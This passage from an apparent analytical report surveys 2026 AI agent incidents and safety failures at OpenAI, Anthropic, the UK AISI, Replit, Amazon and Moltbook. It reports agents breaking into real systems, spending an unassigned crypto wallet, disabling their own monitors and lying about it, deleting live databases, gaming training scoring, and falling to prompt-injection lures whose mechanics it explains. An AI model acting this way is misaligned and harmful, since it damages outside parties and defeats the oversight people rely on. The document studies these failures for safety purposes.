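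*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) explains that most of these cases dated from May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. In one, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automatic grader marked some of its answers correct. In another, on 26 June, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September.

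On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual product safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

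Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had logged the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government then made the breach public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026).

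The prime minister's office heard about the breach three months after it happened. For nearly eight weeks of that time, OpenAI had no record of what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. The next four weeks of delay are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team already knew. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days.

The Medicare breach also weakens the defence that OpenAI had to remove safeguards to measure hacking, because that agent's job was to look up health statistics. The breach happened three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and no one at OpenAI seems to have known about it when the ExploitGym tests restarted.

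According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had targeted a German wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial did not address the claim about executives.

In October two agents weakened their own monitoring. On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agent had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat, and that it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. On 6 October OpenAI discovered that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed its monitor while moving a program, to make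 the code match an example, and had then told the user that it had not removed it.

OpenAI did not rate these incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Neither agent seems to have done anything worse while unmonitored. But both were doing internal coding work, where OpenAI's monitoring had been strongest before July. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) mentions several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. An agent that can edit the code around it can also edit its monitor, unless someone blocks its access to the monitor. OpenAI says it is making its monitors harder to disable. It thinks the agents may have been too persistent in following instructions, but it doesn't yet have a "satisfying explanation".

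## Incidents at Anthropic and other developers

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to look for similar behaviour in its own hacking tests. Staff began searching old records on 23 July and by the next day had found three break-ins that nobody at the company had known about.

### Four tests with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that an outside firm, Irregular, built. Each test required a model to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. But because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, the test machines could reach the internet. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to break out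 of their sandboxes, the Claude models only had to use the open connection. The Claude models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect released models, as is usual in such tests.

In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the test's fictional one because their names nearly matched. It accessed a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data, and in at least one run it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to invited customers, published malicious software on a public registry. The registry removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it, so the damage could have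 been much worse.

The third break-in began when a test automatically shut down its target machine after 24 hours. An internal research model searched for the missing machine and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after recognising the company's name.

These three break-ins took place in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. Someone who read a random 1% of these runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99^6) of seeing at least one of the six.

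Anthropic's search missed a case because the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts quickly overlooked a set of runs with internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. Between these attempts, it broke into someone else's machine, changed its settings, and read one person's personal information.

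Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. In September Anthropic reported that this search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. That is much better evidence than the first search provided, although Anthropic again relied on its own model to review the transcripts.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, draws a wider lesson. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably reveal widespread misbehaviour by its models. He asks how it can be sure, when it found these break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed one.

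### A reassessment that left a gap

Anthropic had put considerable effort into assessing whether its safeguards were keeping up, so organisational inertia is not an easy explanation for its incidents. In early April 2026, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives three reasons. Its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using autonomous agents on a much larger scale, and it was adding infrastructure quickly.

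Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. The engineers reduced the number of accounts with access to customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and tightened the isolation around the company's own workloads. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

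Anthropic wrote in August that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run in outside firms' environments. It had largely relied on a single layer of defence there, the configuration of the test environment. Its instructions to the models set no boundaries, nobody had properly checked that the environment was sealed, and no monitor was ready to stop a run. Anthropic has since set rules for outside testers.

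The gap probably came from first securing what most needed protection. A test network contains no model weights or customer data. In July Anthropic acknowledged that a network of fictional companies "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing in it is real. That view was reasonable only while models could do little harm from inside such a network. The office assistant's owner could make the same mistake by securing every computer that holds customer records but forgetting the spare laptop where the IT department tests new versions.

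Anthropic assumed that the test environments were sealed and relied on that assumption until July, although it had failed by January at the latest. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew of the open connection. The models had sometimes written that their targets looked real, but nobody had read those transcripts. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar listed several questions that it thought Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of such an incident.

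Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic didn't think they posed significant risks at that level of capability, but it gave a general warning that its standard of rigor was "insufficient for more capable future models". By then, without anyone at Anthropic knowing, an early version of an older and weaker model had already broken into a stranger's machine.

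The connection was open because of an ordinary error. Inertia plausibly explains why one error was enough to cause a break-in, since Anthropic had kept a practice that depended on nobody making a mistake. The evidence for inertia is weaker than in OpenAI's case, where responders had seen agents misbehaving and let the tests continue.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic described the break-ins as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so they arguably had reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. The company was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

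In September Anthropic revised this diagnosis. It still blamed the open connection, but also blamed biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task). It admitted that in July it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers took the results the model had received during the incident and showed them to fresh copies of it, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, while the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident. Part of this difference arises because nobody had asked the model whether the results were real, and it didn't address this for 27% of them. But it described the remaining 72% as simulated.

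The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, and changed what it saw. With stronger signs that the network was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead roughly 45% of the time, about as often as before. It abandoned the real registry only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

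A reminder to stay within the named targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. This suggests that stating the rules once may not be enough when a company leaves an agent to work for hours.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. In replays, it continued to engage with the company's system 69% of the time. A notice in the system's output that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and a direct instruction to stop reduced it to zero. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented this break-in even with the connection open.

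The internal research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it had looked in July. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when they gave it a way to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up. A working command for ending an impossible task is a safeguard that takes little effort to add, and it might have prevented two of the four break-ins.

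These experiments are limited because the replays used simulated responses, other AI models graded many of the results, and Anthropic was investigating its own products. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent inquiry. The two diagnoses are compatible. Anthropic thinks a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, but sealing it would not have made Mythos 5 less prone to ignoring evidence.

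Biased reasoning can also disable a second safeguard, the monitor that Anthropic uses to review agents' work afterwards. In a test, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers showed it only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. The failure resembles the monitor hijacking that Shavit and colleagues warned about, except that the misleading text came from the agent itself.

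### Training tasks that outran their checks

Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but it suspects that flawed training contributed to the incidents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software scores the results. If a task is impossible or its scoring is easy to fool, the model may get its best scores by cheating. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of its Mythos Preview model's training because the model had begun to game the scoring.

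By spring, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the environments it used for production models and spent about a month rebuilding the software and the review process. It flagged more than 10% of those environments for problems such as exploitable scoring or broken tasks, and put them back only after they were repaired and passed a new review.

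Human reviewers still dismissed some valid flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Rasmussen's account of work pressure may help explain this. Each flag needed a human decision, problems arrived faster than people could fix them, and dismissing a flag takes less work than repairing an environment. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

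To learn how much such flaws matter, the company trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models, including Mythos 5, never did. This is good evidence that flawed environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't establish how much they contributed to the four break-ins, because the experiment concentrated flaws that are normally spread across a much larger set of tasks. Anthropic also found that the milder biased reasoning it saw in training did not increase as training went on.

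Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one of them on tasks meant to teach appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable, and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. The choice was deliberate rather than a result of inertia, but the people who made it had poor evidence about the risk they were accepting.

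### Accidental training on reasoning

Another mistake damaged the evidence that investigators use. Monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, so developers try not to let this text affect the model's score. A model that loses points for writing "I'll cheat here" may stop writing it but still cheat.

In April, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview's reasoning had been accidentally exposed to the scoring in about 8% of its training episodes. The same fault had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing, and a separate, much smaller fault had also exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the repetition is the main problem and that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding the smaller fault.

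Redwood thinks someone could easily have found the larger fault by inspecting 100 random inputs to the scoring software. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance that all 100 were sound would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in the earlier models should have taken a few hours, and building a fairly reliable check a couple of person-weeks. It admits that it is speculating about what happened inside the company, and that the smaller fault would have been much harder to find by inspecting random inputs.

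The exposure may have done less harm than the 8% figure suggests. It was confined to computer use, office work and some science tasks, where the scoring may have depended only on whether the model finished the job. But if another AI model did the scoring, it could have marked down an open admission of cheating without being asked to. Redwood itself cautions against treating the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic wasn't relying much on written reasoning to argue that the model was safe.

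Anthropic largely accepts the criticism of its processes. Its April admission of insufficient rigor covered errors in training, and during the freeze it added technical measures to stop such leaks. Its August risk report, which thezvi quotes, lowered the estimate for Mythos Preview to 5.1% of episodes but put Mythos 5 at 2.7%. Anthropic also wrote that it had previously believed almost all the leaks were gone, but then found more. thezvi reads the new figures as lower bounds. Some of Mythos 5's exposure may date from before the freeze, but Anthropic has repeatedly thought the problem was nearly solved, so it has good reason to doubt its next estimate.

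This also makes the break-ins harder to investigate. Anthropic's researchers say they trust a model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than their other methods. If training has taught Mythos 5 to leave things out of its reasoning, that evidence is less reliable than it appears.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

The August risk report also disclosed a gap in a much older safeguard, the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged roughly 133 million messages and replies with the models.

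A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the log of suspicious messages, so anyone checking the log would have found nothing wrong. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

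This assessment was wrong from the start because Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its February risk estimate from "very low" to "low", and it thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps remain undiscovered. Anthropic may look worse than its competitors partly because it published the mistake. The Next Web noted in August that no competitor had released anything comparable about its own safeguards.

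A smaller incident in the August report is a better example of organisational inertia. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) recounts that an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started helper agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover the employee's use of AI, so the company learned of the problem from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

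### The UK institute's open internet connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and AISI could measure what a capable attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

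Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent failures. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

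AISI's explanation describes the clearest example so far of an assessment going out of date. Its staff had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". They already used fine-grained network controls in all their other evaluations. They also had a public warning when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion four days before the runs began. That left little time to redesign the test, but probably enough to postpone it.

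In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. OpenAI's agents caused most of their trouble on tasks that no model had solved, and two of Anthropic's models lost their targets. A chatbot given an impossible question usually gives a wrong answer, so a broken test wastes some time and produces a bad score. An agent may keep looking for a solution elsewhere, so checking that a test can be solved is also a safety measure. Seemingly impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

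AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, and staff had no monitor for the agents' actions.

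## Companies that give agents access to their own systems

The break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI mostly happened in tests, without the production safeguards. A company that buys an agent normally gets those safeguards. But it also connects the agent to its own mailboxes, customer records and databases, and it may have no one who studies how the model behaves.

### What agents can now reach

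Many developers connect agents to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from November 2024. A developer writes a small program, an MCP server, that gives the agent one or more tools, for example to search a mailbox or send a payment. Developers publish many of these servers, so outsiders can see what people are equipping agents to do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers, gathered over the 16 months to February 2026.

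Stein had a language model sort the tools by their effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen specialists checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. To estimate which tools people use, Stein counted downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all downloads, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Total downloads meanwhile grew from about 80,000 to 14 million in just over a year.

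Downloads show interest more than use. A single download of a payment tool may come from a developer who tries it once or one who runs it all year. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The figures also leave out private tools. The trend is more trustworthy than any single percentage, because these flaws in the data would probably have to change a great deal in 16 months to produce so large a rise.

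Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. A company that gives its agent a tool for sending payments knows what it has allowed the agent to do. If it gives the agent an employee's browser, the agent gets access to everything the employee is logged in to, which few people could list from memory.

Stein also tried to measure stakes, using an American survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most action tools support occupations in the middle of that scale, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the exception, with public servers that can make payments rising from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools tend to handle the less critical parts of the job. For example, a medical tool may process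 images but not authorise prescriptions.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the scale rates how important a job usually is, not the worst harm it could credibly cause. A tool that edits files counts as medium-stakes whether the files are holiday photos or the only copy of a customer database.

Many deployers are also careful. Stein cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. This limits how far errors compound. An agent that errs on 0.1% of its steps has only about a 1% chance of an error in ten steps, though a single wrong step can still delete a database.

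Users can switch such limits off. *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, an essay on limits for AI development, argues that people once proposed to keep agents from acting online and now debate only permissions and monitoring. It mentions a coding agent whose setting nicknamed "yolo" turns off both the approval prompts and the sandbox. Someone who knowingly uses that setting has taken a deliberate risk, but if a whole department uses it because a colleague's instructions included it, that is better described as normalization of deviance.

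### Prompt injection when the agent can send data out

Prompt injection works because a language model receives a manager's request and a supplier's email as one stretch of text, and nothing in that text reliably shows which words the model should obey. In a chatbot this is mostly a nuisance, but it becomes a security breach when an agent reads text that a stranger can write, can access private data, and can send data out.

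An agent can send data out through a tool that appears only to read. If it puts a customer's phone number into the address of a web page and opens the page, whoever runs the site receives the number. Stein's study counts internet search as a perception tool, so the rise in action tools doesn't capture this danger. The danger is also easy to create by accident. The office assistant's owner might approve access to supplier emails in March, customer records in May and a browser in June, each for a good reason, without anyone considering all three together.

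OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes an attack that outside researchers had reported the year before. An email about a company restructuring told the reader to look up an employee's name and address, and said the reader's "assistant tool" had full authorization to submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. If a thief sent such an email to ten people, and the attack had an independent 50% chance of working on each person's assistant, the chance of it working at least once would be 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%.

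Early attacks gave the model direct orders. According to OpenAI, the most effective ones now resemble the lies that con artists tell people. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss them, because a well-written false request is as hard to recognise as any other lie, and the filter often lacks the context to judge it. OpenAI concludes that developers should design agents so that a successful attack does limited damage.

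It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive him, so his employer gives him rules and also uses a computer system to cap refunds, which limits how much the company can lose to one lie. In ChatGPT, OpenAI tries to detect when the model is about to send an outsider something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

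This is a considerable change from chatbot practice, which put most of its effort into stopping the model from going wrong. It also brings back a human check at the point when a mistake would become irreversible. However, a user who sees many such requests may start approving them without checking, as Shavit and colleagues warned. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, but that count would leave out any attack that succeeded unnoticed. Four months later, OpenAI's own research environment fell short of the principle when a single weak package store let agents reach other companies.

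Four research teams demonstrated four different ways to break agents within ten days in July 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*. By August, criminals were developing their own tools for attacking agents through hidden instructions, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Those sums are small compared with bank fraud, but they show that these attacks can be profitable.

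### Two weeks with six agents

In February 2026, researchers gave six AI agents their own email accounts, file storage, a command line and access to the chat service Discord, then invited colleagues to try to break the agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al.) describes what twenty AI researchers managed to do in two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to messages, tools and a lasting memory.

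In the first case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret, a made-up password she had emailed it. The agent agreed but then revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its entire email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. After she confirmed, it wiped the local account and lost access to its mail. It never properly verified that the secret was gone.

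The agent rightly asked for approval before a destructive step, but it asked the wrong person. A rule requiring confirmation works only if the agent can tell whose confirmation counts, which is hardly an issue in a chat with a single user.

Elsewhere, agents disclosed sensitive information, obeyed strangers, used up computing resources and passed unsafe practices to one another. Galileo Research (2026), in a summary of the study, mentions an agent that refused to "share" emails containing personal information but complied when asked to "forward" them. Two agents talked to each other in a loop for about an hour. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not.

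Some failures happened without an attacker. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly because they hadn't told it when to stop. They spent several days refining that instruction.

Shapira and colleagues say they were looking for weaknesses, not estimating how often agents fail. Twenty people who set out to break something will usually succeed. The researchers also gave the agents unrestricted command-line access and ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. A company that follows the advice should do better. But an assistant that answers suppliers has to read what strangers send it, so its owner can follow only part of the advice.

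### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was allowed to change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

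The agent broke the freeze without anyone hijacking it. It had been told not to make changes, but no control prevented it from changing the live data. A freeze can work as an agreement among programmers because people who break it answer to their colleagues, but for the agent it was only more input text.

Lemkin already had reason to doubt that the agent would follow the instruction. In his post announcing the deletion, which appears in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he wrote that he had been eager to get back to work that morning despite the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes". Tom's Hardware reports that he had also complained of rogue changes and invented data before the deletion. He kept using the agent, which was fairly reasonable in an experiment but less so once the experiment contained a database he cared about.

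The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the system back. He recovered it by hand. As The Stack points out, Replit's guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes, although the guide referred to the development environment. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement. He had treated it as a report from someone who had checked, but it was a chatbot's answer and needed checking. The same caution applies to the agent's widely quoted confession that it had "panicked", which is text the model produced when he asked for an explanation.

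Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". The company introduced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the two databases is an old precaution against human mistakes and required no new understanding of AI, so honest surprise is a weak explanation for not introducing it sooner. Inertia is plausible, but proving it would require evidence that somebody at Replit had seen agents ignore freezes before Lemkin lost his data.

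Later deployers had even less reason to be surprised by such accidents. Replit's had been public for fifteen months when, in October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, and the show was weeks from release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

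### Amazon's disputed outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes to a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. This account comes from the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, as summarised by The Standard.

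Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with none. The outage affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said that no customer had contacted it about the outage. According to The Decoder, it also called the involvement of AI "a coincidence" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

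The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Amazon accepts that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Afterwards, Amazon required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

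Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the environment. But a company that gives an engineer broad permissions also relies on the engineer's judgement, and most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a fault in it. If Amazon set the permissions expecting that hesitation, they became too broad when an agent started using them, even though the settings stayed the same. Similarly, the Therac-25's old software became dangerous once the interlocks around it were gone.

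It is unclear whether anyone had a warning sign beforehand. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the Financial Times's sources calling the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", but people often say that afterwards. An earlier, similar accident would be much better evidence. The Financial Times does report a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon first said that this outage had not affected a customer-facing service of its cloud business, and then that the claim that a second event had affected the business was "entirely false". On the undisputed facts, ordinary error set off the outage. A permission rule that had suited human operators may explain why one wrong setting was enough to cause it, but nobody outside Amazon can confirm this.

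### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and send each other messages. In January 2026 the security company Wiz examined it and within minutes found a way into its entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Exposing the key this way is normal for the database service Moltbook used, provided the site's owner sets rules on which records each visitor may see, but Moltbook had no such rules.

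Anyone could read 35,000 email addresses, the private messages between agents, and 1.5 million tokens that each gave control of an agent's account. Some agents had put passwords for other companies' services into their private messages, so the mistake also exposed accounts outside Moltbook. Wiz reported the problem late on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours later.

An ordinary configuration error explains the Moltbook case well. Wiz had found the same kind of error in other products whose owners let AI write the code. No agent was hijacked, and none made a mistake while carrying out a task. Moltbook's founder said that he hadn't written a single line of the code himself. His assumption that the site was safe to publish was wrong from the first day, rather than becoming wrong later. There is no sign that he was warned before Wiz contacted him, and he then fixed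 the error quickly.

Agents still made the error more dangerous. Visitors could change posts as well as read them, so an attacker could have hidden instructions in a popular Moltbook post for thousands of agents to read. Some of those agents might have had access to their owners' mailboxes and files, so the attack could have done more harm than a forged post that misleads readers on a forum for people. Wiz lists such an attack as a possibility and doesn't report that anyone carried one out.

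### Whether deployers reassess

News reports are a poor guide to how deployers usually behave, because they miss companies that prevented an accident by tightening their agent's permissions in time. Surveys could include those companies, and there are two that did not come from vendors selling protection for agents.

The World Economic Forum found that 64% of organisations in 2026 assessed the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. 40% of organisations did so periodically and 24% only once, while about a third had no process. According to AB magazine, the sample was 804 people in 92 countries, including executives, academics and officials. People who answer surveys on security probably work for organisations that take it seriously.

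Smaller firms look less prepared. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that, between August and December 2025, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had measures in place against the security risks. That figure probably understates how prepared businesses are, because some of those without measures were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet.

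Neither result shows whether a company reassesses an agent when it adds a permission. Even a periodic review may come too late. A review every March would have caught the office assistant's new power to release payments nine months after the assistant gained it.

Security vendors offer more dramatic numbers. A Cloud Security Alliance paper, produced with the company Token Security, found that 65% of organisations had suffered a security incident caused by an AI agent in the past year, according to Claw Times. More than half of British firms say that an agent has "gone rogue" and affected their business or customers (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*). These counts are unreliable because respondents can count anything from a clumsy email to a deleted database as an incident, and companies that sell protection benefit from high numbers.

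Lists of incidents have a different weakness, because they omit harm that nobody notices. The security company Cyera reviewed more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 for *Agent-Inflicted Damage* and counted 344 cases of harm to organisations, 188 of them with no outside attacker. This suggests that agents' own mistakes deserve at least as much attention as hijackings. But hijackings could be badly undercounted, since a company will notice a deleted database at once but may never discover that an agent emailed its customer list to a thief.

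A list of incidents also doesn't give a failure rate. The 188 failures would be about one for every 53 agents if companies had 10,000 agents at work in that period, but about one for every 5,300 if they had a million. Nor does a rising count show whether agents are becoming less safe. If incidents grow tenfold while use grows a hundredfold, the risk per use falls by 90%.

Even counting the agents is hard. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, and one person with a short program could register any number of agents. Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's researcher as saying that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI.

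## Reassessing when a model becomes more capable

Suppose the vendor replaces the model inside the office assistant with a stronger one. The company hasn't given the assistant any new permissions, but it assessed a model that stopped when a script failed, and the new one may look for a way around the failure. The company might learn this only from an accident. The developer, having tested the new model before selling it, is much better placed to notice that an old assessment no longer holds.

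Since September 2023, AI developers have been publishing frontier safety policies to manage risks as models become more capable. Each policy sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twenty companies have promised to write one. By December 2025 there were twelve such policies, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

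### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or make a new assessment. To set one, the developer names a harm, such as a large cyberattack, and works out what abilities a model would need to cause it. The developer then chooses tests for those abilities, decides what result would make its existing safeguards inadequate, and states which safeguards it will add if a model reaches that result.

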